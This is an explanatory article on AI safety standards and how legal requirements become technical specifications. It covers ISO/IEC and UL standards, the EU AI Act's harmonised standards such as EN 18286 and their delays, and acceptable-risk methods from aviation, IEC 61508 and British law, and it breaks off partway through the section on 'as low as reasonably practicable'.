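# AI safety standards and how legal requirements become technical specifications

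## What is an AI safety standard?

An AI safety standard is an agreed document that sets out what the people who build, sell or run an AI system should do, test and record to keep it from causing unacceptable harm. Lifts, pacemakers and railway signals have had safety standards for generations, but the main international standards for AI are recent. The one that defines the field's current vocabulary dates from 2022, and the one for managing an organisation that uses AI came out in December 2023.

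A law usually names a result (risk must be acceptable, a system must be robust) without explaining how an engineer would achieve or prove it, and standards fill that gap. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without standards, every company would have to invent its own proof, and every assessor would have to judge each proof individually.

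National bodies from around the world belong to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and to its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The drafting rules for their committees formally define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). A checklist on a company's website does not meet this definition, however good it is, because no outside body approved it and people who disagreed had no chance to object.

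*Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports that researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop could not find a single concise definition of "safety". Some had in mind a car that never exceeds the speed limit, some a system that withstands attackers, and others a system that can explain its limitations to the people around it. The label "AI safety standard" therefore covers documents on quite different subjects, and several of them do not have "safety" in their titles.

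### Laws, guidance, codes and company policies

Self-driving cars are subject to nearly every type of rule, so they illustrate the differences well. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. From January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), manufacturers will have to test their systems rigorously, have their safety governance audited, monitor the vehicles continuously and record data. These requirements are legally binding in the countries that apply the regulations.

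A regulator's guidance is weaker. It shows how officials intend to use their existing powers, and a company that departs from it breaks no rule but risks an unfavourable response from those officials. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, sought comments on guidance about exemptions for companies that want to deploy automated vehicles commercially. A company's own policy is weaker still, because the company writes it and can change it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), for example, describes the robotaxi company's internal procedures.

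Codes of practice resemble standards, and people often confuse the two. The European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission describes such codes as similar to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at its request to support a law. But only harmonised standards can bring a "presumption of conformity", the legal assumption that a company following the standard has met the matching parts of the law.

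According to ISO and IEC's drafting rules, an ordinary standard has no legal force of its own, but legislation or a contract can make it binding by referring to it. For example, if a hospital wrote an AI standard into a purchase agreement, a supplier who ignored it would be in breach of contract. Following a standard also does not guarantee that a company is within the law. The British edition of the AI vocabulary, BSI's *Information technology* (2023), carries a notice that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

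The title "standard" can also be misleading, because a mandatory standard works as a law. For example, in August 2026 China released a safety standard for autonomous driving systems that China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) calls a mandatory national standard.

### "Shall", "should" and "may"

The legal weight of a sentence in a standard depends on its verb. In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement, which is a criterion that someone can check objectively and that a company has to meet to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks a permission. Drafters reserve "must" for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law of nature or the need for buildings in Japan to withstand earthquakes, so it does not mark a requirement of the standard.

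Suppose that under a standard for a hospital triage tool, the supplier shall record every case in which a nurse overrides the tool, should review the records monthly, and may store them off site. Only "shall" marks a requirement, so a supplier could review the records once a year and still conform, but not if it lost half of them.

Recommendations can still have consequences in court. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief 2/15*, warn that after an accident a judge may decide that a company knew of the non-binding content and should have followed it. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and to consider leaving it out if it is not.

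A company conforms to a standard when it meets every applicable requirement, marked in the text by the word "shall". It can declare this itself, or a certification body can audit it against the requirements and issue a certificate. An accreditation body may in turn check that the certification body is competent. Accreditation for AI is still limited. *ISO 42001 explained*, a guide to the AI management standard from the certifier DQS, describes the accreditation arrangements as under construction.

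### The bodies that write them

ISO and IEC have a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes their AI standards. CEN, Europe's general standards body, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical standards body, have members from 34 countries, some outside the EU. Since June 2021 the two have run a joint committee, JTC 21, to draft AI standards, including those that support the AI Act. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is the third body that the EU recognises for this work. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also publishes standards, including IEEE 2846, which covers the assumptions that a self-driving car's software makes about other road users.

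These bodies borrow from each other. CEN and CENELEC adopted the international AI vocabulary unchanged, and the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), required members to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards by December 2023. The text that SC 42 had agreed internationally thus became a national standard in 34 countries.

The United States has relied more on a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Strictly speaking, it is an agency's framework rather than a standard, although *Science of Safe AI* lists it among safety standards and people in the field commonly treat it as one. It describes outcomes for an organisation to aim for, without "shall" requirements, and NIST does not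 issue certificates for it.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety standards across all industries share a small vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers call Guide 51, sets it out for people who draft these standards. An electric kettle can illustrate its terms.

The boiling water in a kettle is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and the harm is a scald. The risk combines the scald's probability and severity, so the same kettle carries more risk in a kitchen with a toddler, who is more likely to pull the cord and would suffer a worse burn. In Guide 51, probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and whether they can avoid the harm. The *Risk lexicon* from OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, defines risk similarly.

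Guide 51 ranks safeguards, which it calls "risk reduction measures." Designers should first try to remove the danger from the product, for example by giving a kettle a wide base that is hard to tip. They should then add guards, such as a lid that locks. A warning in the leaflet comes last, because people may not follow it. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. For a kettle it never reaches zero, since someone can always pour hot water over their own hand.

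ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. ISO and IEC discourage the adjective "safe" and recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because buyers take "safety" to mean that there is no risk. Under this definition, anyone who calls an AI system safe has already made a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, but the definition does not settle who is entitled to make that judgement.

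### What each kind of standard lets a buyer conclude

A buyer who reads that a product "follows an AI standard" has learned very little until they know which kind.

ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is a vocabulary standard. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives defined by humans. Some of its other definitions differ from everyday usage. For example, a system is autonomous only if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, which would exclude most cars described as autonomous in the press. If two contracts cite the standard, a buyer can conclude that they use a term in the same sense, but the citations are not evidence about any product.

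ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it applies to an organisation rather than a model or product. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) requires an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessment, assessment of AI systems' effects on people and society, internal audits, management reviews and the correction of failures. Certificates also go to organisations, and the holders presented in Bureau Veritas' *ISO 42001:2023* are Dubai Police and the telecoms company Fastweb. The organisation decides the scope of its system, which may cover only part of a larger company, so a careful buyer checks the scope on the certificate first.

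The buyer can then conclude that an auditor found a working routine for noticing and handling AI problems. This is useful to know, because a supplier without such a routine will probably take longer to find its faults. But the certificate is weak evidence of how any one model behaves. The standard sets no pass mark for models, so a company could follow every procedure in it and still release a poor one.

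ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), describes how to identify, analyse, treat and monitor AI risks. It follows the clauses of ISO 31000, the general guide to risk management, and adds remarks on AI in some places. For several principles the entry reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018", while the entry on changing risks adds that some systems continue learning after release. SC 42 wrote the document as guidance. When a supplier claims to follow it, the buyer learns which method the supplier uses but gets no list of requirements to check.

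UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, applies to a particular product, such as a self-driving car. The third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The manufacturer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600 lists the topics the argument must cover and some of the evidence it must include. For example, a manufacturer claiming that its car perceives its surroundings well enough must report at least how often the car misses real objects and how often it detects objects that are not there, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which worked from the standard's voting draft.

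UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, has no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. Whoever creates the safety case therefore defines "safe" and argues that the vehicle meets that definition. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes this latitude in detail. UL 4600 also calls for a self-audit and an independent assessment, but the assessor may be an employee, and success earns no special certificate. "The only people that know about it are the people in the room", Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting, is quoted as saying in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

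A regulator still learns more from a safety case than from a management certificate, because the safety case is about a specific vehicle on specific roads and someone has checked its argument for flaws. But the acceptable level of risk has to be set elsewhere. The BUILD America 250 Act, a proposed US law, would set it for trucks. According to UL Standards & Engagement's summary of the bill, manufacturers would need a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one without the automation.

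A **test-method standard** fixes how to measure something, so that two laboratories examining the same system get comparable results. In November 2026 ISO published a standard for showing that results from simulated driving are trustworthy enough to support a safety evaluation, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. A buyer can conclude from such a standard that a reported number means what it appears to mean, but not that the number is good enough. Bisconti and Galisai doubt that any general AI standard can settle that. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis, so they would leave thresholds to standards for particular sectors.

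### Risk to people and risk to an organisation

The risk from a kettle is a risk to the people near it. ISO 31000 instead defines risk as a deviation, good or bad, from an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 adopts this definition, and its introduction gives the purpose of risk management as creating and protecting value.

A company might sell a symptom checker that occasionally tells someone having a heart attack to stay at home. Under the Guide 51 definition, the risk depends on how often this happens and how severely patients are harmed, even if the company never learns of the resulting deaths. Under the ISO 31000 definition, those deaths count through their effect on the company's objectives, which may include treating patients well and certainly include avoiding lawsuits. Unexpectedly high sales would also count as risk under this definition, as would a cheaper competitor, which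 is irrelevant to a safety analysis.

The two approaches overlap in practice. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to watch for effects on privacy, fairness, safety and human rights, and ISO/IEC 42001 includes a separate impact assessment. Both can cover discrimination, which Guide 51 leaves out because it limits harm to people's health, property and the environment. But an organisation chooses its own objectives, so it also decides how to weigh an injury to a member of the public against a late product launch. A regulator therefore cannot rely on a company's risk register to judge danger to the public.

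Standards bodies already know that their definitions of risk differ. The summary of BSI's general vocabulary, *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002), refers readers to Guide 51 for safety questions. ISO/IEC 23894 includes a note that standards define "risk" in significantly different ways and that this often causes confusion. Europe nevertheless adopted the standard unchanged in February 2024, as iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) records. For the quality management system that the AI Act requires of companies, however, the Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's. It asked CEN and CENELEC to write a new standard, which became EN 18286.

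## How does a standard connect a law to the company that must obey it?

Quality management is one of the subjects that the AI Act leaves to standards. Accuracy is another. For example, the Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, and Article 15 requires such software to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Engineers at a company that sells this software have to decide what to measure, on whose applications, and which result is good enough. If an inspector later disagrees with them, a harmonised standard gives both sides a text on which to base their arguments.

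### Why legislators leave the detail out

European legislators used to write technical detail into the law. Negotiations over one type of product could last years, and the finished directive sometimes required designs that manufacturers had already abandoned. In 1985 the member states agreed that legislators would set "essential requirements" and standards bodies would work out how to meet them. Most EU product law still works this way. An essential requirement states a result to achieve or a hazard to address, "without specifying the technical solutions for doing so". That definition comes from EU guidance and appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which reproduces part of the draft of EN 18286.

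Legislators could have written detailed specifications into the AI Act itself. A 2008 European Union decision, which serves as a template for product laws, allows this where health, safety or clarity requires it. But they had good reasons to hold back. The Act covers exam-marking software, border-control tools and parts of medical devices, and no single error rate would suit all of them. It also took more than three years to get from proposal to publication, and a committee can in principle revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law, although the AI standards have so far missed every deadline. I think political convenience also played a part, since a law is easier to pass when nobody has to defend a specific figure in it.

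### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements that the standards should cover. It sent the first request for AI in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The final Act differed from the proposal, and in September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, so the Commission wrote a new request, C(2025) 3871. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) keeps the ten subjects of the first request: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that a system meets the law.

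The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. CEN and CENELEC also had two months from notification to submit an updated work programme, so the plan was due at almost the same time as the finished work.

The request limits what the drafters may write. Their definitions cannot contradict the Act's, and they may build on an international standard only if it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. Where applicable, they must include objectively verifiable test methods and criteria. Each standard must also have an annex, called Annex Z, that links its clauses to provisions of the Act and lists the relevant requirements the standard does not cover. A clause that only refers to another standard does not count as covering what that other standard covers.

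JTC 21 then writes a draft. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend the meetings as "European Counsellors" and raise problems early, but the Commission says they take no part in the drafting.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments at home and vote. To pass, it needs the support of enough members, and those members must represent enough of the population, so a group of small countries cannot pass it alone. A formal vote on the revised text normally follows. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip that vote for delayed AI standards that succeed at enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this exception as temporary.

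Publication by CEN and CENELEC does not give a standard any special effect under the Act. The Commission first assesses whether the standard accurately reflects the legal requirements. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette, and the presumption of conformity begins.

### What the presumption does for a company

Under Article 40 of the Act, the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that the cited standard covers. The European Commission says this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to disprove conformity. Without a standard, the seller of the applicant-ranking software would have to justify its choice of test data and accuracy measure from scratch. If a cited standard covered accuracy, the seller could instead show that it had followed the relevant clauses, and an inspector would need evidence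 that the software still breached Article 15.

The presumption is rebuttable, so an authority can still examine the software and order the company to correct it or take it off the market. Under Article 82, an authority can also require action on a system that complies with the Act if it finds that the system still presents a risk. A member state or the European Parliament can object to the standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

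A buyer can easily mistake another European standard for one that brings the presumption of conformity. In early 2026 the national bodies were voting on whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, as a European standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes that nobody intends to harmonise it under the Act. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore bring no presumption, even if the standard's number began with "EN".

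### What happens to a company that ignores the standard

Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act are voluntary, as the draft of EN 18286 states, so a company faces no consequences merely for not following one. For each essential requirement, a provider may use cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, its own technical solution, or a combination of these. CEN's text gives the example of a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors and uses a method it developed in-house from a detailed risk assessment.

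The company then has to describe its solution in its technical documentation and persuade an authority that it works. If it fails, it faces a penalty for breaching the Act, which for most duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for smaller companies, whichever is lower). Departing from the standard is probably more realistic for a large manufacturer with its own test laboratory than for a start-up, which will usually find the standard the cheapest way to show that it complies.

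Under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, can assess its own system if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards. If it does not apply them, it must use a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a member state. If the standards do not exist yet and no common specifications replace them, every such provider needs a notified body.

### James Elliott and the legal status of standards

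Private organisations write harmonised standards, so their place in the legal order was long unclear. The EU Court of Justice addressed the question in 2016, in a dispute about crushed stone. James Elliott Construction had built a youth facility in Dublin with stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. Pyrite in the stone made it swell, and cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings. Elliott sued Irish Asphalt, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone.

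The EU court held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law. A private body had written the text, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and given it legal effect by publishing a reference to it. The EU court can therefore settle the meaning of a clause in EN 18286 if two national courts read it differently.

The same judgment also limits the presumption, which did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the stone was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law. By analogy, a company whose recruitment software follows every cited standard could still lose a contract case against a dissatisfied customer.

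A standard's legal status also affects who may read it. National bodies sell standards, and the German body charged at least €173.40 for the enquiry edition of the draft on risk management, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). In March 2024 the EU court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The European Commission cites that ruling in its request for AI standards and accepts that people may apply for access to those standards.

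### Common specifications, the Commission's fallback

If the standards bodies refuse a request, or deliver a standard that is late or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical rules itself as "common specifications". A system that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. They are harder to depart from than a standard, because a provider that does so has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

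The Commission can use this power only if it has requested a standard, and no standard for the requirement has been cited or is expected to be cited within a reasonable period. The missed deadlines satisfy part of that test, but a "reasonable period" could still include another year of waiting. If a standard covering the same requirements is later cited, the Commission must repeal its own specifications. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission whether it would use such specifications to replace deficient standards.

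According to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, the Commission also began drafting interim guidelines in case the standards are not ready by the 2027 deadline. Companies can use guidelines to see how the Commission interprets the Act, but guidelines are a weaker fallback because they do not create a presumption of conformity.

### EN 18286, the first standard to get through

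The public enquiry on EN 18286 closed at the end of January 2026. The draft failed because too few members voted in favour and their votes carried too little population weight. It received 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's newsletter. The project editor proposed answers to them, and the working group scheduled five days in London in March for requests to reconsider. Because the draft had failed at enquiry, the new shortcut did not apply and the text needed a formal vote. It passed in June (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026).

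Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The citation came less than nine months after a failed vote, which is quick for this committee.

The October 2025 draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements. This is narrower than the definition in ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which includes meeting customers' expectations. Recruitment software that satisfies employers could therefore still fail on quality under the draft. The draft's definition of harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights, so it covers unlawful discrimination against applicants as well as injury.

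Annex ZA connects the standard to the Act. In annexes of this kind, a table lists each legal provision beside the clauses that cover it, so the Commission and the courts can see which legal requirements the standard is meant to cover. The relevant provision here is Article 17, which lists what a quality management system must contain. The pairs below illustrate the method by matching headings from the October 2025 draft to that list by subject. They do not reproduce the annex, and the published edition numbers some clauses differently.

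| Subject | Clause in the 2025 draft | Matching point in Article 17(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | 4.4 | (a) |
| Design and development | 8.3 | (b) and (c) |
| Verification and validation | 8.4 | (d) |
| Choice of standards or other solutions | 4.4.3 | (e) |
| Data management | 8.5 | (f) |
| Monitoring after release | 9.4 | (h), with Article 72 |
| Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | (i), with Article 73 |
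| Roles and responsibilities | 5.3 | (m) |

One row in Annex ZA covers incidents. The Act requires procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Clause 9.5 turns this requirement into "shall" statements, and an auditor can check the company's records against them. If the company conforms, it can use the row to claim that it has met the matching point of Article 17.

EN 18286 mostly does not cover the requirements for the AI system itself. A provider needs other standards or its own solutions to meet Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data, Articles 12 to 14 on logging, transparency and human oversight, and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EN 18286 requires the provider to choose a way of meeting each of these requirements, but making that choice does not by itself meet them. Article 11, on technical documentation, is a borderline case. The Commission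 requested no separate standard for it and expected the quality management standard to cover much of it.

A company could therefore run an exemplary quality system and still sell software that ranks women unfairly low. The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 would help it defend the quality system but not the ranking.

In its 2024 wording, Article 40 attached the presumption for high-risk systems to Articles 8 to 15, but not to Article 17. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, refers more broadly to standards that give a presumption for "requirements or obligations", which better fits a standard on Article 17.

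### Where the other standards stand

Everything else in the request was still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated. The stages below come from ETUC's February 2026 newsletter, DIN's catalogue and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

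| Document | Subject | Main article | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry edition June 2026; DIN now marks its edition withdrawn |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development; due to go to the Commission by June 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | 10 | In development; due to go to the Commission by June 2026 |
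| prEN 18229 series | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12–14 | In development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12, in part | Enquiry closed February 2026; in development in July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development, July 2026 |

In February the prEN 18229 series had two parts, the second of which covered accuracy and robustness. The July data sheet shows three parts, one each on logging, transparency and human oversight, and its selection of major standards includes no general one on accuracy and robustness. For the seller of the recruitment software, this is the most important gap.

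JTC 21 is also preparing a report on how these documents fit together. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the report as purely informative, with no presumption of conformity. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, and it points developers of those models to the voluntary Code of Practice.

### How late standards moved the law

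Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products a year later. CEN and CENELEC had missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and then the extended one of August 2025. The EU responded by moving the law's dates in Regulation 2026/1744. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old dates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

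After a sixteen-month delay, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months.

The Act did not make these duties depend on standards, and legislators write essential requirements so that an assessor can apply them without any. The argument for delay was practical. According to the European Union's amending regulation, late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities were likely to raise costs so much that the original date could not be justified.

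I find this argument reasonable as far as it goes, but it gives a voluntary document considerable power over a binding law. People who apply for jobs get the Act's protection sixteen months later because a committee, among others, was late. Some of the effect will last longer because of a grace period for systems already on the market before the new dates. A company that has sold one unit of a high-risk system by then can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This will matter less for software that changes every few months than for a device that stays the same for ten years.

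The Commission originally proposed a transition period that would begin only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest the rules could apply. The final regulation has only the fixed dates. Another delay in JTC 21 would therefore not postpone the duties automatically, although legislators have now shown that they are willing to change the dates. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first group of rules applies.

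### Other routes from standard to law

US federal agencies can give a private standard the force of law by naming a particular edition of it in a regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with parts of the boiler and pressure vessel code written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Unlike a European provider, which can substitute its own method, a reactor operator needs the regulator's permission to depart from the code. The law also stays tied to the named edition until the agency changes the regulation, even if the engineers have published a better one, which is a serious drawback for a subject that changes as fast as AI.

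Standards play a much smaller role in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models are the most computationally demanding. They must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The law doesn't prescribe a particular standard or presume that a developer that follows one is in compliance. But developers must comply with the framework they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may therefore be legally required to follow a standard if its framework promises to, though it can avoid this by wording the framework more vaguely.

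China divides its national standards into mandatory ones, with numbers that begin "GB", and recommended ones, marked "GB/T". Recommended standards are voluntary, but companies may not make, sell or import products that don't meet a mandatory one. China's rules for labelling AI-generated content rely on a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, that specifies how services must mark text, images, audio and video. A company that dislikes this method cannot use its own and argue that it works as well, although the maker of fall detectors can do so in Europe.

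## How did older industries turn acceptable risk into specifications?

A labelling rule is easy to check because an AI-generated image either has the label or doesn't. Acceptable risk is harder to specify. Guide 51 ties it to the current values of society, which an engineer cannot look up. Aviation authorities chose a number. British law compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it would remove, and the standard for medical devices leaves manufacturers to write their own criteria. These methods all depend on facts about the product that AI developers often lack.

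### One in a billion per flight hour

American and European rules for large aircraft require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on this rule, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure is extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. In calculations, this means an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour.

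The figure goes back to Concorde, which the British aviation authority began assessing in the 1960s. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Serious accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. A new design should do no worse, so all of its catastrophic system failures together may have a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour.
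4. An aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind. If each gets an equal share, the limit for one failure is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The last step relied on an assumption made for convenience. *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), explains that nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the overall target until engineers had analysed all its systems together. The authorities therefore assumed "arbitrarily" that there were about 100 such failures. An aircraft with 300, each exactly at its limit, would reach three times the overall target.

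The JAA judges what risk people should accept in the third step, and defends that judgement only by saying it "seems reasonable". Passengers were already boarding aircraft that carried this risk, which is some evidence that they accepted it, although few could have known the figure.

If a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet will fly 75 million hours. A type of failure at the limit of one per billion flight hours would occur 0.075 times on average, so nobody would expect it. But 100 types of failure, each at that limit, would together cause seven or eight accidents on average. The FAA says its figures are not goals or expectations for accident rates, and it keeps them because safety in service has remained acceptable.

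Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ per hour for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people other than the flight crew, and about 10⁻⁵ per hour for one that significantly reduces safety margins. Accident statistics can also use flights or departures instead of hours, but the International Federation of Airworthiness argues that time of exposure relates best to people's lives.

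### What the aviation number leaves out

A manufacturer cannot comply by calculation alone. Under the rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA will also reject a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure does happen. It acknowledges in its guidance that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, so a result up to three times the limit can still pass.

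Manufacturers reach such low figures by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. For example, a backup might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed unnoticed, while the main system fails once in a million hours. The chance of losing both is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. This calculation is correct only if the two failures are independent. If both systems draw power from the same supply, one fault can disable them together. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

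Aviation authorities do not use numbers for everything. The JAA considered it infeasible to assess how many errors remain in software after testing, so developers follow a separate standard, DO-178, which covers how they write and check software. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. The FAA also does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews or mechanics.

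The FAA exempted evacuation equipment from the probability rule because too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out the probability, and the agency could not define suitable scenarios for manufacturers to analyse. It instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

### From a tolerable accident rate to one component

Chemical plants, railways and factories use an international standard called IEC 61508 for electrical and electronic systems that keep people safe, such as emergency shutdown systems and railway signals. IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine whose rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the safety function must cut out the motor and apply a brake that stops the blade within one second. The specification also has to state how reliably this function must work, and for this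 machine it requires "SIL 2".

SIL stands for safety integrity level. There are four levels, and a poster from the instrument maker PR electronics lists their ranges:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
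| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of the standard's fifth part, shows how to choose a level for a safeguard that rarely has to act:

chance of failing when needed ≤ tolerable accident frequency ÷ accident frequency without the safeguard

Suppose a chemical vessel would overheat and burst once in 50 years without protection, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 200 times it has to act ((1/10,000) ÷ (1/50) = 1/200), which puts it in SIL 2. But a system that fails once in 100 times is at the edge of SIL 2 and would allow a burst every 5,000 years, so the engineer should specify the figure as well as the level.

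The required SIL also depends heavily on how often the danger arises, so an engineer can't choose a level without knowing that frequency. If the vessel would overheat every two years, the system could fail at most once in every 5,000 times it was needed, which would require SIL 3.

IEC 61508 converts a tolerable frequency into a safety integrity level but does not set that frequency. The IEC draft suggests that regulators, the companies that create the risk and the people exposed to it agree on one. A revision, CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61508-5:2025* (2025), was still a draft for vote in May 2025 and again gives examples of methods for choosing levels.

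The draft separates random failures from systematic ones. A relay that wears out fails at random, and engineers can estimate how often. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, so every copy of the system has it. Installing two identical shutdown systems protects well against a worn relay but hardly at all against an error in the specification. Each level therefore also requires certain engineering methods, which become stricter from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

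### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British law developed a test for acceptable risk that sets no numerical limit after a miner's death. The unsupported side of an underground road collapsed on Mr Edwards and killed him. The law required mine owners to make such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable, and the National Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in every mine.

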